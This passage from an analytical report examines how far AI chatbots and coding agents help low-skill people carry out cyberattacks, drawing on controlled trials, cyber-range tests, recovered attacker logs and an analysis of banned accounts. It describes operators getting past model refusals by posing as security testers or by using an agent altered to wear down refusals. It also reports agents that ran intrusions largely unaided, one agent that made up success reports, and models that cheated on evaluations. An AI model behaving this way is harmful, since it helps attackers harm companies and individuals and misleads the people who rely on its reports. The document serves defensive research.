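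In the trials described here, the comparison group had internet access or simply no AI. This is a weak baseline for attacks that beginners can rent, because it leaves out renting, but a research institute could hardly have volunteers buy illegal services. The baseline is fairer for a break-in at a particular company.

Volunteers also have less reason than attackers to continue after hours of failure, and no reason to worry about the police. A trial usually gives them a day at most, while a beginner with a grudge can keep trying for months.

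### RAND's trial with people

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps lower-skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds, some of whom knew a little about security. They had up to eight hours for three attack chains, which covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

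Half of the participants could use leading AI models of the time as chatbots: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half had no AI.

Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, novices' completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI, and technical participants' was 5 points higher. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, so they could easily be due to chance.

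RAND's figures are compatible with no uplift from AI on the easiest chain, but also with substantial uplift. Suppose, with invented figures, that each group had 39 novices, and that 12 finished without AI and 19 with it, a gap of 18 percentage points. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. A trial would need roughly 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

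On the more difficult chains, when almost nobody in either group finishes, the measured uplift is close to zero however much the AI helped along the way. The failures still show that a 2025 chatbot and a full working day were not enough to get a novice through a difficult attack. The technical participants did little better.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think the chatbots gave people some basic skills and the motivation to carry on. If they are right, AI's main effect in 2025 was on the earliest steps from intention to harm, where people give up before getting started. So they advise AI companies to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and tell corporate security teams to expect more persistent ones.

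Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, their slower times would raise only the AI group's average, so the speed-up for an individual novice may have been larger than 2.2 times.

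Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what people could get from chatbots with safeguards on, the kind most low-skill operators have.

### RAND's retest with an agent

Sperisen and colleagues, all four of whom had worked on the first study, retried the same challenges with the coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour each, at a total cost of under $20. The researchers wrote straightforward prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and intervened only to deal with processes that had hung.

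Both models were publicly available. RAND published the results in June 2026, when most attention was on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve challenges that nearly all of their human participants had failed. They concede that some people would find the installation daunting, although a chatbot can help with it.

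However, the operators in the retest were researchers, not novices, and they knew the challenges were solvable. A beginner might describe the goal badly, mistake a slow process for a broken one, or give up when the agent reported a problem. These obstacles are smaller than learning to hack, and many beginners would probably have succeeded because the prompts were simple, but RAND did not measure how many.

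The effect of safeguards on real attacks is also uncertain. Safeguards evidently did not prevent the models from solving these practice challenges, but hacking exercises are a normal part of security training, and a model might still refuse to attack a named company.

One of the models also used progress that a different model had left behind on the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning to companies that clean up only partially after a break-in, because the next attacker's agent may be able to build on what remains. It also means that at least one run was easier than starting from nothing.

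### Why the agent did better

A novice with a chatbot has to relay every command and result by hand. If a command fails and prints 40 lines of text that he doesn't understand, he might paste in only the last line, even though the cause is in the third. Without the third line, the chatbot may suggest a fix for the wrong problem.

An agent receives all 40 lines and can test a correction within seconds. A novice who needs three minutes per exchange gets through 160 in eight hours. An agent that takes ten seconds per step gets through 360 in one hour, without becoming tired or discouraged. These figures are illustrative, but the difference matters a great deal in hacking, where most attempts fail.

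Research on biology supports the idea that novices can hold AI back. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using AI models, even though the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

But RAND's retest used newer models, added an agent scaffold and removed the novice, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. AISI tracks the length of security tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long human experts need for them. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have about tripled in the eight months between the chatbots of August 2025 and the agent of April 2026. Better models alone may therefore explain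 a good part of the difference in results.

A trial could separate these effects by giving one group of novices a current model as a chatbot and another group the same model as an agent. It would also measure how often beginners fail with an agent, the most useful number missing from RAND's work.

### Other trials

Two trials gave opposite results for novices in biology, a field where researchers worry about AI help with dangerous pathogens. Neither trial involved hacking, but together they show how much the type of task matters.

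Zhang compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems that they could solve at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that the experts had attempted.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the other trial, in which 153 novices attempted a series of practical tasks in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025. The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole series, compared with five (6.6%) in the group with only the internet. The AI group appeared to get somewhat further through the intermediate steps, much as RAND's novices did best on the early questions.

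The obvious explanation is that an AI model can answer a question completely but can't do physical lab work. Hacking is more like Zhang's tasks, because an agent can do all of it on a computer. That is a reason to expect larger uplift in hacking than in laboratory biology once agents are good enough. The later parts of a crime, such as collecting the money and staying out of prison, depend more on the outside world.

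Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking practice challenges, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition with 36 challenges. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. RAND's trial had found a hint of the opposite, with novices gaining more than technical people.

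The competition is weaker evidence about uplift because the organisers did not assign the agents at random, so less skilled teams that chose to use an agent may have differed from those that did not. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the value of human training. But the finding is plausible for agents that often make mistakes, since experienced players can spot errors that beginners can't. An agent that completes the task unaided, as in RAND's retest, removes much of the experienced player's advantage.

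Few researchers have yet studied beginners working with AI agents. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier evaluations focused on AI solving single challenges without human players. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed novices using an agent framework for capture-the-flag challenges, but their case study examines how people learn rather than how much damage they could do without learning anything.

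### From single challenges to whole networks

A real break-in usually involves more than one machine. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent must work through, starting from inside the network or at its edge. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6, one of the two models in RAND's retest, came second, completing an average of 16 steps. An agent could therefore solve all of RAND's challenges and still get only halfway through a small, weakly defended network.

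OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The builders had planted a route for the attacker in the earlier ranges, but they planted none in Zero Energy and followed many standard defensive practices.

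AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The table combines them with figures from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
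| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The researchers gave the models a goal and administrative control of the research part of the network, but no further help. Both successful models devised their own techniques and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The test is relevant to low-skill operators because the human contributed so little, and anyone could have typed the goal. But several conditions made the test easier than a real attack, or different from anything a member of the public could do.

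AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has them, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened them at launch and vets anyone who wants broader access. The results therefore apply to low-skill operators only if they get around those safeguards or an open-weight model of similar ability becomes available. In mid-2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match closed models' later jumps in ability.

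Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to notice the attack and respond. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the builders had to disable a built-in Windows security feature for technical reasons, and that the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which removed some ways in but left less to search.

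An error in the network's set-up gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The test is therefore strong evidence about moving through a network but weak evidence about getting into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

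AISI describes the results as a lower bound, and says that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human steering the agent might improve them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. An expert would probably improve the models' performance, but the biology results suggest that a novice might reduce it.

GPT-6 Astra never failed a completed run on the simulated network Zero Energy, but that success does not carry over to every target. Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, uses a suite of challenges in which models look for unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, elite.

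### What the tests leave out

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a failed attempt uses only time and computing, so an agent can make hundreds of them. On a real network, many of those attempts would set off an alarm. AISI acknowledged that the ranges it used before Zero Energy had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people who can detect and counter an attack, although such tests would cost much more and their results would depend on how good the defenders were.

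An exercise by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, shows how much defenders vary. Its professional testers attacked two organisations at the same time with the same methods. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), staff at one organisation caught the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and nobody responded. These skilled testers still took over the Windows network at both, but a beginner who lost access within minutes would depend on the AI agent to find another way in.

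The tests underestimate what real attackers can do, because real attackers choose their own targets. A trial participant who can't solve the assigned challenge fails, but a criminal can move on to another company. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one company in fifty had a weakness an agent could exploit and each attempt cost $5. A successful break-in would then cost about $250 on average. Attackers do seem to favour easy targets. The NCSC wrote in a blog post that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

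Scores can mislead because AI models sometimes cheat on the tests. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that reaches the flag through a shortcut in the test set-up has shown some ingenuity, but that shortcut will not exist in a company's network.

All these tests end when the agent gains access to the target system and the participant finds the token. A real thief would still have to find something worth stealing, get somebody to pay for it and collect the money without revealing his identity. No trial has asked novices to do any of that, and it would be hard to design one that was both realistic and legal.

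## Intrusions by low-skill operators using agents

In 2026, security researchers began publishing cases in which someone had used an agent to attack real companies and the researchers had recovered the agent's records. These cases continue past the point where a controlled trial ends, which is when the participant finds the token. The records usually contain both the person's instructions and the agent's actions, so they show who did what more clearly than a victim's damaged network does. Most of the records came to light only because the operator made a mistake.

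### Fourteen companies and a CV

The fullest record comes from *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026 by the malware research group OALABS. An intruder was using a server that belonged to a friend of the group to attack other people. Before cleaning the machine, the friend copied the intruder's working folder, which held two coding agents, Claude Code and the less-used Codex, with full logs of more than 1,000 sessions. The researchers had Claude write a program to sort the logs because there were too many to read through.

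The intruder's copy of Claude Code came from a software developer who used it to design websites on a rented server. Somebody broke into that server on 2 February 2026, and two weeks later the intruder copied everything on it to a machine he controlled. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, his folder also held other people's stolen copies of Claude, so he probably did this routinely. Nobody has published a figure for the cost of the campaign, which was presumably billed to the people whose agents he had taken.

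The attacker's instructions were mostly vague. Claude searched the targets for exposed services, identified weaknesses that might apply, wrote the exploit code, checked that it had gained access and collected the data. OALABS concluded that the attacker "did not need to be an expert operator". He also asked Claude to edit his CV, which gave his full name, location and education. Later, while checking whether one of his own machines had been hacked, he confirmed his home internet address. The researchers believe he is a young man living in Ethiopia.

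The CV shows that the man was careless about secrecy, but it is weak evidence about his skill because good programmers can be careless too. The vague instructions are better evidence, although an expert might also type very little if a few words were enough. The strongest evidence comes from OALABS, which went through the whole history and found the agent supplying structure and technical work that he seemed unable to supply. He was not a complete beginner, since he could control servers remotely and move a working agent from one to another.

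The agent broke into at least 14 companies. After each break-in it wrote a report that included an estimate of what the stolen data might be worth, and in one session it ranked the victims by likely ransom. Claude blocked nine requests in all and Codex one, mostly at this stage. The operator got past most of the blocks by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. He ended up with a list of ways to make money, such as extortion and selling access, but the logs contain no confirmation that he earned any.

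A kit could have done part of the same work. Many of the weaknesses were already public, so a patient beginner could have combined published exploit code with a free scanning program. He would still have had to match the code to each company, repair it when it failed and decide what to do once inside. No kit did that for 14 different networks. The agent therefore probably helped the operator a lot in running the attacks, but it gave him only advice on cashing out.

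### A hundred websites for $5,000

Around 2 October 2026, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, was searching the internet for exposed copies of a free AI problem-solving program that hackers had started using. He found about two dozen whose owners were using them for malicious work, and he could watch because the copies were exposed. Reuters broke the story and identified the victims from the same records. Claims Journal carries the Reuters account in *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026).

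The most active of these operators was a Chinese-speaking hacker who began attacking online shops in the USA, Canada, Australia and Japan on 25 September. The instructions to the agents outlined the kinds of attack the hacker preferred in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By the middle of October, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100, including those of the farm equipment maker Deere and the appliance company SharkNinja.

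That is a success rate of about 1 in 12. Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 of computing, or roughly $50 per break-in and $4 per site tried. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, so a hundred would take 2,300 hours. The campaign had been running for only about 500 hours, so the agents must have been working on at least four or five sites at once, not counting failed attempts. The same work would have kept a small team busy full time.

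The harm is much less certain than the number of break-ins. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took, if any. Deere said it had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed", and SharkNinja said the site held only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site run by a supplier. Two smaller businesses confirmed that the hacker had got in, and the other victims Reuters contacted did not reply. These answers make it likely that the break-ins were real, but victims have reasons to play down their losses.

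Nobody knows how skilled this hacker was. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, was impressed by some of the agents' methods. In one case they found no way into a large company's main application, so they looked for other systems connected with the company and spent hours on a subtle flaw in one of them. "It's not script kiddie stuff," he said. But he was describing the agents' work, which reveals little about the person who typed the instructions. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) makes the same point about investigations generally, stating that sophistication is no longer "a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". The hacker knew enough to name some tactics, but a novice might have picked those up from a forum.

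An exploit kit would have been a poor substitute for these agents, which spent most of a day on a single site and sometimes found flaws particular to it. No exploit kit did that, and a competent hacker would charge more than $50 for a day's work. It is unclear how many of the 100 sites were compromised through subtle flaws and how many through old ones that a free scanner would have found. If most of the flaws were old, the agents added much less than Fagerland's best example suggests.

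The losses are clearer in a case that the Israeli firm Gambit Security documented in September, in which agent-driven intrusions reached 25 companies and took at least 600,000 credit card records. Whitehead (2026) apparently describes the same operation in *One Operator, 1,951 Prompts, 600,000 Card Records*, and reports that one person gave 1,951 instructions over five days. If so, that averages about 78 instructions and 24,000 cards per company. The operator's skill is again unknown. Stolen card records still have to be turned into money, but criminals have traded card numbers for decades, so this thief had a much shorter route to profit than the man with the CV.

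### BabidiGhost

On 20 November 2026, SOCRadar, a security firm that sells monitoring of criminal forums and leaked data, published the case with the clearest evidence of low skill. It named the operator BabidiGhost. He worked from a server he had hijacked from a small French business and left its home folder open to the internet. The folder contained his instructions, the agent's logs and about 10 gigabytes of stolen data.

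One attacker typed 1,801 orders in plain French over nine days. *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his French was full of spelling mistakes, and *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn't* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that he could not find the files his own agent had produced. The agent wrote the scanning programs, the exploits and the code that carried the data away, and it changed tactics without instructions when something blocked it. Somebody had altered it to wear down the model's refusals, and the model refused only 41 of 5,779 requests.

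The agent targeted more than 50 organisations, mostly banks, insurers, payment firms and town halls in Belgium, France and Switzerland. SOCRadar studied 14 of them closely. The agent got fully into two and partly into three, failed against four and only scouted the other five. It took an insurer's customer database, and it took archives from at least 13 Belgian municipalities, where a weak administrator password protected the files. The banks did better, and a cryptocurrency exchange withstood more than 180 attack scripts. Five full or partial intrusions out of 14 is not a reliable success rate, because SOCRadar presumably chose the targets with the most to study.

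The operation continued after the model provider cut off the agent's access on 14 November, although the first account treated the cutoff as the end. A week later, SOCRadar published *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026), for which it had examined the server that ran the agent. Activity there went back to 16 October, and the last order was from 25 November. The agent had tried 19,979 copies of a dashboard program that companies use to look at their own databases, and had taken control of 1,093.

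ThreatRoundup lists further victims from this second server, including a United Nations office in Kenya, a French local government body and a Brazilian state court. It also notes that SOCRadar now rated the operator's skill "low-to-moderate", up from low in the first report. He had been running at least 15 rented servers, which takes either some competence or an agent that can do it for him.

His gains seem small compared with the number of break-ins. He emailed Belgians fake tax fines of €52, and 7,647 of the emails arrived. SOCRadar found at least seven captured payment cards. Even if all seven came from those emails, fewer than one recipient in 1,000 fell for the scam. The stolen data also included bank account and social security numbers, which he may have sold or meant to sell. The theft harms the people whose data he took, whether or not he made money from it.

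The agent made up results at least once, so SOCRadar counted only those that other evidence supported. Anyone reading recovered logs faces the same problem, because the logs include the agent's own reports of success, some of which may be false. An operator who can't check the work will believe these reports.

The agent's recorded bill for using the model came to about $27. This allows a comparison with the Chinese-speaking hacker and with Blackhole, the leading exploit kit of 2012:

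| | Targets tried | Successes | Success rate | Approximate cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-speaking hacker, 2026 | over 1,200 sites | over 100 | 8% | $50 |
| BabidiGhost's dashboards, 2026 | 19,979 servers | 1,093 | 5.5% | 2.5 cents |
| Blackhole, 2012 | visitors to hacked sites | – | 9–14% | 3 cents |

The costs are not strictly comparable. The 2026 figures cover only the models, while the Blackhole figure covers only the traffic, not rent for the kit. Taking over a company's dashboard is also worth far more than infecting a random home computer. But the gap of about 2,000-fold between the first two rows reflects a difference in the work. BabidiGhost's agent repeated one attack on a long list of addresses, which kits have always done cheaply, while the other hacker's agents studied each site separately.

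A kit could therefore have taken over the dashboards. SOCRadar found no previously unknown vulnerability in the operation, and dozens of public projects contained exploit code for the flaw through which the insurer lost its data. But a kit would have stopped after gaining access. BabidiGhost, who had trouble finding his own files, had his agent go on to export databases, maintain its access and help use the stolen information for fraud.

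He also depended on more capable people, much as Blackhole's customers depended on Paunch. A skilled French-speaking group, which SOCRadar had described in September, had put the altered agent together. BabidiGhost was the second operator SOCRadar saw using it. The agent was therefore a kind of kit that could adapt to each victim.

### Two earlier cases

Two cases from before June 2026 are less detailed, and both look more like the kits of the past.

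In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a person in Britain had been using Claude to build ransomware and sell it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic found the case in its own account records and judged that he could not have written or repaired the important parts of the malware himself. The press called the product "no-code ransomware", as in Forrester's *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware*. Anthropic identified no victims.

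This case is new in that the seller himself lacked skill. The makers of the Virus Creation Laboratory and Blackhole were programmers who supplied people without skill, whereas this seller's customers were relying on code that he did not understand. If it stopped working, he could only ask the chatbot to fix it.

Even a beginner could already make professional ransomware for free, because somebody had leaked the LockBit gang's program for generating it in September 2022. Other criminals soon used the program. The main advantage of the seller's version was that it was new to antivirus companies, as it was for Virus Creation Laboratory viruses in 1992. The uplift to his customers was probably small, but the seller gained more because he acquired a product to sell.

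The same report by Anthropic describes an extortionist who used its coding agent against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. He is a doubtful example of a low-skill operator because he gave the agent a written guide to his preferred methods. The agent still decided how to get into the networks, which data to take and how to frame the demands. The following month, Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using the same product to attack about thirty organisations, but its members were certainly not amateurs.

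In February 2026 Amazon's security researchers reported that in five weeks one person had used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 company firewalls, which control traffic between a company's network and the internet. Amazon found files from the campaign, including AI-written attack plans, on a publicly accessible server. Intelligibberish's *A Low-Skill Hacker Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in 5 Weeks* (2026) describes the operator as having limited hacking skills. He then took over some of the networks behind the firewalls, collected passwords and targeted the backup systems, which is how many ransomware attacks begin.

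In the first stage, the operator found firewalls whose control pages were open to the internet and tried weak or commonly used passwords on them. A kit could have done most of this, and the Mirai botnet had spread in much the same way. Intelligibberish attributes the campaign's success to "basic security failures at scale" and argues that AI lets more people take advantage of them. The agents' contribution is easier to see behind the firewall, where each company's network was different. Numbers for that part are missing, and 600 firewalls does not mean 600 networks fully taken over.

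What the AI did in each case is a better indication of the trend than the number of targets. The ransomware seller used AI to write a program, but a person still had to carry out the attack. In the cases from autumn 2026, agents did nearly everything between the first instruction and the stolen data. The counts of 14 companies, 100 websites and 1,093 dashboards are not good evidence of growth, because the units differ and the case involving 600 firewalls came before all three.

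### Careless operators get found

Nearly every case here came to light because the operator made a mistake. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* notes that "actors make mistakes and chatbots leave artifacts". The man with the CV left his agents on someone else's server, the Chinese-speaking hacker's control panel was open, and BabidiGhost exposed his home folder. Trend Micro found a lone operator in May 2026 because he had accidentally exposed his whole working environment. An open folder on the attacker's server gave the security firm CloudSEK its record of a three-week campaign to steal cryptocurrency.

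This distorts the evidence. Careful operators are missing from the published cases, and a beginner with a good agent and some sense of how to stay hidden may be doing better than anyone in them. The total number of victims must also be higher than the reported total.

Carelessness also affects judgements of skill, because researchers find an operator through his sloppiness and then partly infer from it that he was a beginner. A sample built this way would seem full of beginners even if they were a minority of attackers using agents. An exposed server is not a reliable sign of inexperience, either. The Hacker News reported in October 2026 on three exposed servers that TrendAI, the business security arm of Trend Micro, had examined after attacks on organisations in Japan. On one, a platform with 44 agents had processed at least 19 organisations with hardly any human work. Another belonged to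 an experienced operator with well-organised records, who used AI only to write tools.

Unpublished failures distort the record in the opposite direction. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 beginners turn agents on companies and 40 get in. If one in ten leaves a server open, researchers will find 20 of them, four who succeeded and 16 who failed. The four successes make a good report, while the 16 failures may get a line each or nothing. A reader would conclude that beginners with agents usually succeed, when four in five had failed.

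Collections of logs from many attackers correct for this to some extent, because they include attackers who failed. Cisco Talos gathered logs that hackers using several of the mainstream coding agents had accidentally exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that hackers "of all skill levels" were developing attacks with AI. But Talos also found that novices had limited success and that prior skill made a great difference. This is closer to the result of the Hack The Box competition, in which agents helped experienced teams most, than to the BabidiGhost case. The Talos logs date from August 2026 or earlier, so they can't show whether the autumn cases are exceptions or whether agents have improved enough for novices to catch up.

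Failures and small successes do sometimes get a full report. The operator Trend Micro found in May used AI to run an influence campaign on Telegram and to attack websites. He cracked 29 administrator accounts, got into one company and emptied one cryptocurrency wallet. Trend Micro concluded that AI increases the scale of such operations but "does not necessarily guarantee large-scale success".

### Who publishes the cases

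Most of the publishers sell protection against the attacks they describe. The page carrying SOCRadar's report on the 1,093 dashboards also offers a free check of what hackers know about the visitor's business, a product demonstration and AI agents for defence. This does not make the findings false, and SOCRadar discarded the agent's unsupported claims when it did not have to. But a firm that sells protection has little reason to investigate whether an old scanning script would have reached the same servers, and none of the reports includes such a test.

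The cases differ in how much outsiders have confirmed. The Chinese-speaking hacker's case is the best confirmed, because Reuters identified the victims itself and several of them acknowledged an incident. OALABS had the complete logs, but the 14 companies remain anonymous, so readers have to trust its count. SOCRadar says it notified the organisations affected in its first report. The evidence about the ransomware seller is in account records that only Anthropic can see.

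The security writer Daniel Miessler's public list, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), gives an idea of how common this problem is. On 17 November it had 289 entries, each an attack since 2023 in which somebody stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. Two or more independent publishers had reported 57 of them, a single publisher had reported 201, and the remaining 31 were known only through an incident database. The list grades 146 entries as confirmed, meaning that somebody close to the case, such as the AI provider or the main investigator, stated that AI played a part and had evidence for it. The grade does not cover the harm done or the attacker's skill, and many entries concern fake voices and videos or state-backed groups.

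The list grew from 27 incidents in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. Miessler warns that it includes only incidents that people noticed and wrote up, and interest in AI attacks rose steeply over the same period. The changing mix of cases is harder to explain by publicity alone. None of the 27 entries from 2024 involved an AI that did attack work itself, compared with 13 of 80 in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026. Reporters may prefer such cases, but they would have been even more newsworthy in 2024, when none were listed.

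The scale looks very different when measured by the number of tools. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) also lists 154 free scaffolds made for attacking. In December 2026, The Hacker News reported that researchers had found 8,427 control panels for one such tool exposed on the internet. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after GitHub had removed the tool, so the removal did little to stop its spread, as with the arrest of Mirai's authors after their code was public.

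The 8,427 panels probably don't all belong to criminals. The tool's stated purpose is testing a company's defences with its permission, so some users are probably professionals, students or curious people who installed it once. Researchers also counted internet addresses rather than people, and one person may use several. Still, attackers had used this tool against organisations in South Korea and Japan. If only one panel in 50 belonged to somebody with bad intentions, that would be about 170 operators, far more than the published cases describe. The count also leaves out anyone who did not leave their panel exposed.

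Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which does not sell security products, also noticed the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the rise affected different sectors, and the agency described the attacks as fast and cheap. The agency found that the attackers were using old weaknesses, as in the BabidiGhost and firewall cases. TrendAI gave the same explanation for the attacks in Japan, writing that AI had added to the attackers' workforce, "but the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

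## What records of banned accounts show

Unlike break-in reports, an AI provider's records include people who asked for help with an attack but never carried one out. In a June 2026 study, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using Claude for malicious hacking. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summary against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques. The account holders ranged from beginners to a state-sponsored group.

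### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding three parts. The person's profile counts for up to 35 points, based on clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known threats and efforts to avoid detection. The model's contribution counts for up to 35, with more points for coding agents than for an ordinary chat window. Actual or potential impact counts for up to 30. The total places the account in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

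Formulas for security risk usually multiply such factors, so a zero in one makes the whole result zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that somebody writes working malware and earns 25 points for profile and 30 for the model's contribution, but gets zero on another factor because he has not yet used the malware on anyone. Multiplying the factors would give him zero, while adding them gives him 55. Guru and colleagues wanted to catch such people early, and also to notice inexperienced users who produce a dangerous exploit by accident, with no bad intent.

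The score ranks accounts by how much attention they deserve. Because it is a sum of points, it does not predict whether an attack will succeed, and someone with 60 points has not necessarily broken into more systems than someone with 40.

### What people asked for

About 69% of the accounts sought help building attack capabilities, and nearly all of those wanted help writing malware. About 65% wanted to disguise code or files, and 55% wanted to disable or get around security software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used the model for lateral movement, which is moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Most people therefore wanted help at the stage where kits and free malware were already available.

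Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the telecoms company's annual study of security incidents, tested how new the techniques were. Anthropic gave Verizon an earlier version of the data, with 793 accounts. For each technique, Verizon's analysts counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that already used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observed techniques appeared in at most one.

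That is the closest thing to a baseline for uplift in the account data, and it suggests that most of the help duplicated something that already existed. But many programs in MITRE's catalogue belong to professional groups that don't share them, and even people with free copies of Zeus needed paid helpers.

The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole set. Guru and colleagues found no better marker of a high-risk account. Part of the gap comes from their scoring method, which gives such techniques the most weight.

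### What a weak correlation with skill means

Guru and colleagues removed the mark for technical skill from the score and found a correlation of 0.28 between that mark and the rest of the score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more skilled of two account holders picked at random will also have the higher remaining score about 59% of the time, slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance. The least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

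The correlation doesn't establish that beginners gained the most from AI, because nobody observed what they would have done without Claude. Suppose a beginner scores 45 and an expert 50, both with Claude's help. The beginner gained a great deal if he could have managed only 5 alone, but almost nothing if he could have reached 43 with a downloaded kit. The records would look identical in both cases. Guru and colleagues write about which people get the most "uplift", but they mean the ones with the highest scores.

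The study includes only accounts with enough detail to match against the catalogue, which probably weakened the correlation as well. A beginner who asked for a virus, got a refusal and left would seldom have produced that much detail. The beginners in the study are therefore likely to be unusually persistent, and more like the experts than most beginners are.

The skill mark is also unreliable. Claude assigned it from each person's instructions and tool use, and it covers both the expertise the work required and the expertise the person seemed to have. A beginner whose agent chose an advanced method could get a high mark for the agent's work. Random errors in the marks would lower the correlation, while crediting people for their agents' work would raise it, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 0.28.

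The finding does support the narrower conclusion, useful to providers, that an account holder's apparent skill is a poor guide to how worrying the activity is.

### What attackers' own logs show

Cisco's threat research group, Talos, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an August 2026 study of attackers' exposed logs. It found that prior skill made a great difference. The study describes individual cases and gives no overall counts.

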